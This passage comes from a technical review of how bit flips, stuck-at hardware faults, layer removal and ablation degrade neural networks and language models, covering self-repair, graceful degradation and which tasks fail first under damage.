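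This seems to contradict Chai and colleagues, who found normalization to be the most robust component. Fewer than 2 percent of the errors they traced to it changed the output, compared with roughly 3 to 6 percent for attention and the multilayer perceptron. But those errors occurred in the normalization step itself, whereas Xie and colleagues studied errors that reached it from the layer before. Normalization can stop a huge number from growing further while erasing most of the correct information about the same token. The loss may not matter for a token in the middle of a long prompt, but if the token is the last one, the model uses its damaged row to choose the next word. This would also help explain why the first generated token is so sensitive.

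The weakest component in Chai and colleagues' tests was the output layer, which scores each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18 percent of errors in this layer changed the output. Sun's and Huang's teams injected faults only into the transformer blocks, so their average losses do not include faults in this layer.

### A few large errors or many small ones

A chip that runs at too low a voltage may make many errors in the same calculation. Xie and colleagues kept the total error constant and varied whether it came from a few large errors or many small ones. In the two sensitive layers, a few large errors ruined the model's performance, but it could tolerate many small errors with the same total. In the other parts, both extremes were fairly harmless, and a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most damage.

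The second result follows from the limits on the size of numbers in these models. Suppose the total error is one million, and the next step can only represent values up to about 100. A single error of one million is cut to about 100 and affects only one number. A million errors of size 1 hardly change anything, since each is small compared with the values around it. But a thousand errors of size 1,000 are each cut to about 100, which leaves a thousand numbers badly wrong. Total error is therefore a poor guide to the effect unless one also knows how many values are affected and which layer they are in.

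### Experts and model size

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each block has several alternative multilayer perceptrons, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Most of the weights are idle at any moment, which could help these models tolerate memory faults. In Sun and colleagues' tests, they tolerated faults better than ordinary models on translation and question answering, but a model with eight experts was slightly more vulnerable than an ordinary one on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that when a model processes a whole prompt at once, some tokens almost always use the faulty expert, and the error then spreads and alters the router's choices in later blocks.

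Huang and colleagues found the reverse on multiple-choice questions. A wrong weight while the model processed the prompt lowered the ARC score of the mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary version. On BoolQ the losses were 1.50 and 2.33 points. It is hard to draw a general conclusion because the differences are small in both studies, each study compares only one pair of models, and the setups differ. Sun and colleagues used two flips and a community-made model, while Huang and colleagues used one flip and a Microsoft model about eleven times the size of the ordinary version.

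Both studies describe the router as a weak point. When Sun and colleagues injected memory faults only into routers, 78.6 percent of the faults changed the choice of experts, and 47.4 percent of those (37 percent of all the faults) changed at least one token of a translation. Yet translation scores fell by only about 2 percent, close to the average loss in their other experiments. Routers contain less than 0.1 percent of a model's weights, so random faults rarely hit them.

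Model size had no clear effect. Sun and colleagues tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and found similar losses from a single fault. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the larger model in each family had fewer crashes and changed outputs overall, but the smaller one did better on some individual tests. At the same bit error rate, however, a model with 21 times as many weights will suffer about 21 times as many flips. Training may change how size affects fault tolerance. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) found that models trained with randomly dropped multiplications became more tolerant of them beyond a certain size, whereas ordinary models were fragile.

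### Why quantized language models looked more robust

Sun and colleagues also flipped pairs of bits in the weights of three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B: the original in BF16, and two quantized to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method. Both quantized versions kept nearly 100 percent of their fault-free scores on four multiple-choice tests, while the original did clearly worse. This surprised the researchers, because each bit of a shorter number carries more of its value. *BitFlipScope* (2025) gives the same reason for testing an 8-bit model, but assumes it rather than measuring it.

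Among integers, a random bit flip changes a shorter number by a larger share of its range. It moves a 4-bit integer by 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 15, an average of 25 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for an 8-bit integer. However, the longer number has more bits that can flip. For image classifiers, *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) derived that these two effects cancel out between 8-bit and 16-bit integers at the same bit error rate. BF16 fares worse than integers because of its exponent bits, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) also concludes.

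An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this account. They switched only Phi's fragile down-projection layers from FP16 to 8-bit arithmetic. Its fault-free accuracy on ARC fell slightly, from 85.20 to 84.39 percent, but its accuracy under first-token faults rose from 81.76 to 83.01 percent. The loss caused by the faults shrank from 3.44 points to 1.38.

Some quantized classifiers did badly because the fault hit something other than an ordinary integer weight. The failures were most severe when it hit a scaling factor that applied to an entire layer. Language models with 4-bit weights usually have a separate scale for each small group of weights, so a wrong scale affects far fewer weights. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) describe one flip in a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B that changed 70 weights at once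 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06 percent. This was a single chosen flip, so it shows that a shared error can be harmless but not how often it is.

The binarized classifiers were also much smaller, received up to 100 flips, and degraded most when the flips hit their activations. Sun and colleagues flipped only two bits at a time in the quantized versions of Qwen, and only in the weights. GPTQ leaves the activations in floating point, where a flip can still produce an enormous value, so there is little reason to expect it to protect a model from computation faults.

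Quantized language models can also fail when many bits flip. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 0.03 percent, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 it rose above 100, the threshold for a catastrophic failure.

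## What happens when activations are stuck, silenced or removed?

A defective circuit can corrupt every calculation that passes through it, unlike a single bit flip in an activation. A stuck-at fault in hardware holds a single wire or bit at a constant value. Researchers also disable parts of healthy networks on purpose to learn what those parts do. In software, they can hold a unit's activation at a constant, set it to zero (silence it), or remove a whole layer.

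If a unit's activation should be $a$ but stays at $c$, a unit in the next layer that multiplies it by a weight $w$ receives an input that is off by

$$w(c-a).$$

The table shows this shift for $w=0.2$ and $a=0.5$.

| What happens to the activation | Resulting value | Shift in the next unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Held at 100 | 100 | +19.9 |
| Top exponent bit stuck at 0 (BF16) | 0.5 | 0 |
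| Top exponent bit stuck at 1 (BF16) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁷ |

Silencing a unit removes only its contribution, while a unit stuck at a large value can add an error of almost any size. The error depends on how far the fault moves the activation from its usual value. If a unit's activation is always close to 50 and its outgoing weight is 0.2, silencing it lowers the next sum by about 10, while holding it at 50 changes almost nothing.

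A stuck bit differs from a constant activation because the number's other bits still vary with the input. It may also do no harm. In BF16, for example, a top exponent bit stuck at 0 does not change any number between −2 and 2.

### Stuck-at faults in accelerator arrays

Many AI chips multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small processing elements that each do one multiplication and one addition at a time. In a common arrangement, each element holds one weight. Activations travel left to right along the rows, and running totals travel down the columns. Each total that leaves the bottom of a column contributes to one number in the layer's output.

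How far an error spreads depends on where the fault is. Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, simulated faults at three locations in an accelerator's grid of processing elements. A faulty link between neighbours in a row passes wrong activations to every element farther right, corrupting all of those columns. A faulty link in a column corrupts that column's running total, while a faulty weight register corrupts only one term of the total.

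Even a fault in one register affects many outputs, because the chip reuses the array. A matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights doesn't fit in an array of 256 by 256 elements, so the chip processes it in 64 blocks, and a single element may handle 64 weights. The chip then runs the next layer on the same array. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) notes that the data therefore pass through the same faulty elements repeatedly.

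In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated an array like the one in Google's TPU chips. They placed stuck-at faults at random in its logic gates and repeated each experiment ten times. With only four of the 65,536 elements faulty, a speech-recognition network's accuracy fell from 74.13 to 39.69 percent. The faults often hit high-order bits of the running totals, and the network's final activations became far larger than normal.

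Ait Alama and colleagues tested each bit position separately on four image classifiers. Stuck mantissa bits usually made little difference, although they did more harm in the column links. Exponent bits stuck at 0 were mostly harmless because such a fault either leaves a number unchanged or makes it smaller. For example, a second exponent bit stuck at 0 turns 1.25 into $1.25 \times 2^{-64}$, which is almost the same as silencing the value. Exponent bits stuck at 1 caused the worst failures. With the top exponent bit of one column link stuck at 1, VGG16's accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, no better than chance.

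The difference in effect between a bit stuck at 0 and one stuck at 1 probably depends on the number format. In *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020), a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97.72 percent to 10.15 percent when the highest bit of its weights was stuck at 0, and to 11.13 percent when it was stuck at 1. Both results are close to guessing among ten digits. Such similar results are plausible for integers, where changing the top bit in either direction changes the value greatly.

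### Working around a faulty element

The simplest repair is a bypass, which lets the running total skip the faulty element. Zhang and colleagues point out that loading a zero weight into the element is not equivalent, because a broken adder would still corrupt the total.

When faulty elements were bypassed, and so silenced, the speech network and a digit classifier lost almost no accuracy even with a quarter of the elements (16,384) faulty. Four faulty elements nearly halved the speech network's accuracy when they were left in use. This comparison of silenced and extreme values is unusually direct because the network and the simulated hardware were the same in both cases.

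AlexNet tolerated bypasses less well because, in this layout, one faulty element removed a whole channel of a filter. Retraining the remaining weights limited its accuracy loss to 8 percent even with half of the elements bypassed. Each chip has its own pattern of defects, so the network must be retrained for each chip. Retraining AlexNet took about an hour, or 12 minutes with slightly lower accuracy.

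Ait Alama and colleagues tried to keep using the faulty element instead. If an exponent bit is stuck at 0, the chip can scale all the numbers down until that bit would be 0 anyway, multiply them, and scale the result back up. This loses little precision in floating point. If the sign bit of a weight register is stuck, the chip can swap two rows of weights so that the register holds a weight with that sign, and reorder the activations to match. For mantissa bits, the researchers fine-tuned the network with the fault included in the simulation. In one small classifier using FP32, this raised accuracy from about 57 to 63 percent, close to the original 63.9. In their tests, the methods added an average of 17.8 percent to the running time.

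They report that scaling restored VGG16 from 0.1 to 72.7 percent after an exponent bit was stuck at 1, but this result is hard to interpret because their list of remedies has none for that fault. Making numbers smaller cannot turn a top exponent bit into a 1, so the scaling they describe doesn't explain the recovery.

Another option is to add redundancy by storing several copies of each weight matrix and averaging their outputs. *XBTorch* (2026) tested this on simulated analog chips that store weights as electrical conductances, with 20 percent of the devices stuck high or low. The redundancy raised performance from below 40 percent to above 80 percent, within 5 percent of the fault-free result.

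### Deleting and swapping layers

Most of these experiments used small classifiers. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during language-model training, most earlier resilience research dealt with transient faults. Evidence on how language models perform without a part comes largely from studies that removed parts deliberately.

Removing a layer silences thousands of units at once, but a language model often keeps working. The main reason is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

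$$x_{\text{next}} = x + f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, and $f(x)$ is the layer's update to it. If the layer is removed, the next layer receives $x$ instead of $x+f(x)$, so it misses one update but still gets everything that earlier layers computed.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, and also swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, except after some changes to the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the model's predictions, which were spread over many tokens instead of favouring a few. Moving the last layer had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

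Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is almost an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers, so all later layers depend on it. In the middle of a model, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still add their updates, and if neither update depends much on the other, their sum is nearly the same in either order.

Later studies found large differences even between middle layers. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the least harmful deletion that Garcia tested raised perplexity by 9.2 percent. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised perplexity by 22.3 percent, more than the 17 percent total from deleting them one at a time (5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent).

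Whether a layer counts as redundant also depends on the test. Garcia chose layers to delete by testing either whether they could be overwritten with a copy of another layer or whether they could swap places. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by the copying test raised perplexity by 48 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for the swapping test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was about 40 percent with either test.

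Studies disagree on whether early or late layers matter more. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites earlier findings that some models can lose up to half of their deeper layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports the opposite trend for both a conventional model and its own design, with deletions after the first layer doing more damage the deeper they were. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining many positions together, could lose its early layers most easily. Depth seems to be a poor guide to which layers matter, except that the first layer is important in models that write one token at a time.

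Average scores can hide what a layer does for a particular task. In *TELL-TALE* (2025), removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions to near zero, while removing layer 3 from a Llama model improved its score on a hard mathematics test. A small rise in perplexity after deleting a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer didn't matter for any task.

### When the rest of the model compensates

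Removing a part can change the output only slightly even if that part did a lot, because later parts of the model may compensate for its removal.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred token. In one example, after they disabled layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more to the score than before. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

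This model learned such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training. Dropout had been proposed as an explanation for these backups, but it cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward redundancy, but they did not test this.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a head that had been adding to it.

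Part of this effect comes from the final normalization step, which Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate offsets 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Removing a head often makes the token's list of numbers smaller overall. Normalization then divides by a smaller amount, which enlarges everything that remains. A 2 percent increase would raise a score of 15 by 0.3, enough to account for all the self-repair in the example above. But the other tokens' scores would also grow by 2 percent, so a lead of 2.5 over the runner-up would grow by only 0.05. This kind of repair therefore does little to protect the model's choice.

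In other cases, the remaining components take over work from those removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help supply "Mary". Removing them lowered the answer margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop of about a tenth understates the three heads' normal contribution, because other components made up for part of the loss.

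However, eight other heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these backup heads at their original outputs to stop them responding, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each separately and adding the results. Joint removal can therefore reveal a role that single removals miss. The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied case. Across 12 further tests, their method of finding backups agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

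### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair happens because a later unit stops counteracting the removed one. Suppose one unit adds 1.0 to the correct answer's score and a later unit always responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the first unit, the second has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the later unit was already cancelling most of the first unit's contribution, not because a backup switched on. It correctly measures what the first unit added after the later unit's response.

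To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later units. They fitted a straight line,

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the later unit's contribution and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed, and −1 with the signal of the opposite statement. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma$, so it contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise.

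Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths reasonably well. But the researchers tested only one kind of question in these models and selected units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

They also found counterweights among the GPT-2 Small heads that handle names. This is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues observed. The backup heads were already contributing before the removal, and their contribution rose gradually as more of the main heads were disabled. Still, removing both groups did extra damage, which shows that the backup heads helped once the main ones were gone, so heads can provide a backup just by responding steadily to a weaker signal.

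If a model in a safety test still refuses a request after a researcher disables one component, the component may have had little to do with refusing, or other parts of the model may have compensated.

### Why zero is not always neutral

Silencing a unit may do more than remove its influence, because zero can be an extreme value for that unit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The midpoint, 4, favours neither. Zero is four times as far below 4 as the normal value for a false statement, so silencing the neuron pushes the model strongly towards "false". Ahmad and colleagues found that, for this reason, the effects of zeroing the main neurons in their models varied greatly in strength from prompt to prompt. Holding a neuron at its average activation was neutral on average, but not for every prompt.

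Zeroing a head's output also disturbs normalization more than substituting its output from unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing its output always caused normalization to enlarge the remaining scores, while substitution did so 91 percent of the time. They recommend either avoiding zeroing or holding the normalization factor fixed during the test.

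## Does performance fall gradually or suddenly as damage grows?

A network can often lose one unit, or even a whole layer, with little effect. As damage grows, its performance might decline in proportion, or hold steady and then collapse. The idea that neural networks degrade gracefully dates from the 1980s, when it was a claim about memory rather than hardware.

### The connectionists' claim

The connectionists were psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind as a network of simple units instead of a set of explicit rules. In *The Appeal of PDP*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) wrote that the performance of one such model "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage". Degraded input means a faulty cue, such as a description of a person with one detail wrong, which can still call up the right memory. They used "damage" to mean removing units or connections.

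One example is a network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units represent the sight and four output units represent the smell, each with a value of 1 or −1. Every input connects to every output with a weight of 0.25 or −0.25, chosen so that all four inputs push each output toward its correct value. An output that should be 1 receives 0.25 from each input, for a total of 1. If one input unit fails, the total falls to 0.75, and if two fail, it falls to 0.5. The signal weakens in proportion to the damage but keeps the right sign.

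Losing half the inputs only weakens the network's memory of the rose, partly because the network stores nothing else. The same weights can also store the sight and smell of a steak, provided the two sights are uncorrelated. With four input units, that means the sights match in two units and differ in the other two. If both of the units that differ die, the rest of the network receives the same input for a rose and a steak, and produces the same smell for both.

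The example also assumes that broken parts contribute nothing. If a fault changed one of the four contributions from 0.25 to −8, the total would be −7.25 and the output would have the wrong sign. Later theory supports the connectionists mainly when broken parts contribute nothing. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2020) proves a bound on the error in a network's output when a small random set of neurons or weights stops working.

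### Tests in the 1990s

Engineers who wanted to build neural networks into chips found the claim too broad. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (2001, first submitted in 1997), Piuri simulated small networks that sorted inputs into six classes. One wrong weight had little effect, but one neuron with a wrong output caused surprisingly many errors. Adding neurons did not reliably help. When the fault was in the first layer of three-layer networks, the smallest networks did badly, as expected, but errors rose again in the largest ones.

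Piuri's analysis explains why some errors disappear. Each neuron squeezes its total $s$ into the range from −1 to 1 with the function

$$f(s) = \frac{1-e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}},$$

which is nearly flat at both ends. An error that lowers a total from 6 to 4 changes the neuron's output only from 0.995 to 0.964. The same error in a total of 0.5 changes the output from 0.24 to −0.64, which reverses its sign.

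Some researchers therefore altered training so that neurons would operate near the flat ends of their activation functions. Others trained networks to keep their outputs close to those of a fault-free copy when a fault occurred. Piuri objects that such methods assume small errors, which digital hardware does not guarantee. Retraining a damaged network almost eliminated the effect of wrong weights but left noticeable errors after neuron faults, especially in the last layer, where no later neurons can compensate.

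Piuri concludes that neural networks are not fault-tolerant by nature, so designers must find the vulnerable parts and protect them. Torres-Huitzil and Girau (2017) review the wider literature on this problem in *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks* and expect it to become more pressing as chips become less reliable.

### Dose-response curves

Plotting performance against the amount of damage is the most direct way to see how it falls. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) did this in *Ares* for five image classifiers and a speech-recognition network, with bit error rates from about one in a billion to one in ten. They stored the networks' numbers in fixed-point formats, so a flipped bit could not produce an extremely large value. They checked their simulations against a real chip, lowering its voltage to cause memory errors, and the simulated and measured results differed by 12 percent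 on average.

When the faults were in the weights, all six curves had a similar shape. Accuracy stayed level at low bit error rates, then declined gradually, then plunged. The plunge typically began at an error rate orders of magnitude higher than the gradual decline did.

These plots use a logarithmic scale for the bit error rate, which makes the plunge look more abrupt than it is. Imagine that one flip in 100 ruins a network and the other 99 do nothing. The share of networks that still work after $k$ flips is $0.99^k$:

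| Flips | Networks still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

On a logarithmic scale, which spaces the rows evenly, the results form a plateau followed by a sharp drop. On an ordinary scale, they decline smoothly from the first flip. The shape of a curve can therefore depend on the axis, and neither plot shows that each network in this example either works perfectly or fails completely.

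The bit error rate also makes large networks look more fragile than a count of flipped bits does. With 16-bit weights, the highest rate that caused no measurable loss was 4 in a billion for VGG16 and 6 in a million for a small convolutional digit classifier, a 1,500-fold difference. But VGG16 has about 135 million weights, so its limit is roughly nine flips. The digit classifier has about 600,000 weights, so its limit is 58 flips, less than seven times as many.

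The tolerable rate varied by up to 2,781-fold between layers of the same network. The largest gap was between a block of convolutional layers and a fully connected layer in a small image classifier. Size explains only part of that gap, since the network has about 28 times as many convolutional weights as fully connected ones.

Reagen and colleagues measured how gradually each layer declined, using the gap between the bit error rate at which accuracy first fell and the rate at which it had fallen by 10 percent. They conclude that fully connected layers and recurrent ones (which process a sequence step by step) decline gradually, and convolutional layers less so. This is at best a rough rule, because VGG16's convolutional blocks declined most gradually of all by the same measure, while those of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, declined least gradually.

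Activations usually tolerated bit error rates at least as high as weights did, and up to 50 times as high in the two largest classifiers. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to the reuse of weights across the image.

### Sudden collapses behind a smooth average

At a bit error rate of one in 1,000, the small digit classifier misclassified an average of 12.2 percent of images across 100 random fault patterns. The median was only 6.8 percent, because a few very damaging patterns pulled up the average. Under the more harmful patterns, the network tended to get about half of the ten digits wrong and the rest right.

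The gap can be far larger in a language model. The 500 trials on OPT-125M in *Rotated Robustness* all used a bit error rate of 0.03 percent and differed only in which bits were flipped. Most left perplexity near normal, but 26 (5.2 percent) collapsed, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. That one trial raises the average perplexity over all 500 by about 13 but leaves the median unchanged.

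The researchers re-injected the faults from some of the collapses one at a time and found single bits, among the 200,000 or so flips in a trial, that could wreck the model. These bits belonged to weights that multiply one unusual activation, whose size reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error therefore does about 30 times as much damage in one of these weights as in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring activation. Catastrophic flips in the floating-point classifiers usually hit an exponent bit, but these weights were 8-bit integers, which have no exponent.

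If every collapse came from one such bit, it is possible to estimate how many of them the model contains. With $N$ fatal bits, each flipped with probability 0.0003, the chance that a trial hits at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^N = 0.052,$$

which gives $N \approx 180$ out of about 680 million bits. This is only a rough figure, since the researchers traced a selection of the collapses and some might need several flips together. If it is about right, doubling the bit error rate would raise the share of collapses to about 10 percent, and doubling it again would raise it to 19 percent. The average would get worse smoothly even though each copy of the model had either survived or collapsed.

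### One equation for seven kinds of damage

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) is the broadest study of how language models decline. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing units in the multilayer perceptrons, and removing layers. The other three were compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT remove the weights that seem to matter least, and GPTQ rounds weights to fewer bits. The study did not include bit flips, so it does not cover faults that suddenly make one weight enormous.

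The models answered 300 questions in each of 16 tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities, science and common sense. Each task came in four formats: choosing among given answers, writing the answer alone, writing it in JSON (a standard format for structured data), and writing it twice with a comma in between. Wang and Bagci recorded most of their predictions, with thresholds for success, before running the tests.

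They first corrected every score for guessing. If $a_0$ is the intact model's accuracy, $a$ the damaged model's and $\kappa$ the accuracy of random guessing, the share of ability that remains is

$$c = \frac{a-\kappa}{a_0-\kappa}.$$

On a test with four options, a fall from 85 to 55 percent leaves $c = 30/60 = 0.5$, so the model has lost half of its ability, although its score has fallen by only about a third. They then fitted the equation

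$$c = e^{-nh},$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and $n$ is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format. At $h = 0.3$, a task with $n = 1$ keeps 74 percent of its ability and a task with $n = 4$ keeps 30 percent.

| Strength of damage ($h$) | Ability left, $n = 1$ | Ability left, $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 30% |
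| 0.6 | 55% | 9% |

More damage worsens performance on both tasks but never changes which task has the better performance. The equation explained 87 to 95 percent of the variation in the logarithmic scores for noise, zeroed weights and silenced units, and 70 to 93 percent for layer removal and compression.

A good fit does not prove that decline is gradual, because Wang and Bagci calculated $h$ from the scores themselves. If a slightly larger dose made $h$ jump, scores on all the tasks would collapse together and the equation would still fit. The way they set the doses is better evidence. For the damages they could adjust finely, they chose doses to leave an average of 95 percent of a model's ability, then 85, 75 and so on down to 8. These intermediate states would be hard to find if models usually went straight from working to broken. Still, two runs with the same type and dose of random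 damage, but in different places, typically differed by 11.7 percentage points on the same task.

### What fails first

The tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the kind of damage. The median correlation in how early they failed was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage to the same model and 0.875 between random damage and compression, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The second result is more surprising because compression methods choose what to remove or how to round to do as little harm as possible. The correlation was still 0.73 without the four most extreme tasks, so it did not come only from a few very easy or very hard tasks.

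The intact model's answer margin best predicted the order in which tasks failed. Wang and Bagci measured this margin as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. In six of the seven models compared, the margin predicted the order better than the intact model's accuracy did, so high accuracy on a task does not by itself make the skill robust to damage.

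A short argument links the margin to the equation. Damage shifts the gap between the two answers by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$, and the model stays right as long as the shift does not wipe out the margin $\mu$. Survival therefore depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The equation also requires the fragility and the strength of damage to multiply together, and a function of a ratio can split into such a product only if it is a power law. Hence

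$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h \propto \sigma^{\beta}.$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ across the eight models was 1.95. With $\beta = 2$, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, which is the difference between the two columns of the table above. But the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and Wang and Bagci made them after seeing the data, so the argument is more convincing than the exact value.

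Within a task, models tended to lose facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often answers appear in Dolma, an open collection of training text. In all eight models, capitals that often appear alongside their countries survived longer as damage grew, with a median correlation of 0.42. How often the country's name appeared made little difference once they accounted for how often the capital's name appeared. As a control, they asked the models to look up three-digit codes in the prompt, which requires no memory of training, and the correlation was only 0.08.

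The answer format affected fragility even more than the task did. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. If choosing has a fragility of $n = 0.5$, a damage dose of $h = 0.3$ leaves 86 percent of the ability to choose the answer but only 30 percent of the ability to write it twice.

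Much of that loss is in formatting rather than knowledge. At intermediate doses, 83 percent of the errors in the write-it-twice format were responses that broke the template, and 79 percent of those still contained the right answer. Function calls, the structured commands agents use to operate other software, failed similarly. Of the errors that damage caused, 68 percent were format failures, and in 77 percent of those the model had picked the right function and inputs. A damaged agent may therefore stop working even though it still chooses the correct action.

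The shared order is regular enough to help predict accuracy. Wang and Bagci measured each compressed model on four tasks to estimate $h$, then used its fragility under random damage to predict its accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 if they assumed that every skill lost the same share of its ability. Fragilities from other model families worked almost as well. The error was still above the 10-point target that the researchers had set in advance. They note that it is close to the 11.7-point difference between repeated random runs, but the comparison is loose because the compression methods don't choose locations at random.

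### Where the order breaks down

The order did not carry over between models under GPTQ. Within each model, tasks failed in roughly the same order under GPTQ as under random damage, but the median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. This is weak evidence that the order differs between models, because it comes from only six pairs of models and a few GPTQ settings. Still, it is enough reason not to assume that one model's losses from quantization will match another's.

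The equation failed more clearly on long answers. Wang and Bagci gave four models mathematics problems with written reasoning, programming tasks, detailed instructions and function calls. They compared each task's rank under noise with its rank under Wanda and counted it as stable if the two were within 25 percentile points. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model were stable, fewer than the 12 they had required. Mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models, which fits the earlier finding that one wrong token can ruin a whole calculation. The failure on long answers limits the equation's value for chatbots and agents, because long answers are most of what they write.

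Damage concentrated in one place may also produce a different order. When the researchers removed a run of layers near the end of Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting order had almost no correlation with the order under noise (−0.04). In two other models the correlation was just over 0.5. They could measure this properly in only three models, too few for the test they had planned. Many hardware faults are also concentrated, so an order measured with scattered damage may not apply to a single faulty component.

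None of the 16 tasks Wang and Bagci used tested refusals or any other safety behaviour. The closest was the instruction-following test among the long tasks, which was consistently in the most robust quarter of tasks. It measures whether a model follows directions about its answer, not whether it declines to answer. If a refusal behaves like a short answer, a model that refuses by a wide margin should keep refusing after it has lost weaker skills, and one that only just refuses should stop refusing early. Experiments that scale up rounding error address this more directly.

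### When "graceful" is accurate

Whether a decline looks gradual can depend on the measure. In a layer-removal study that Wang and Bagci re-examined, removing a fifth of a model's layers cut its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 50.0 to 10.6 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

Correcting for guessing can also erase a difference between tasks. In the bit-flip experiments of Huang and colleagues, the average loss was 5 percent of the intact score on BoolQ and 12 percent on HumanEval. But random guessing scores about 50 percent on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. As a share of the intact score above 50 percent, the BoolQ loss is also about 12 percent. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when Wang and Bagci made such corrections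 or compared tasks in the same format.

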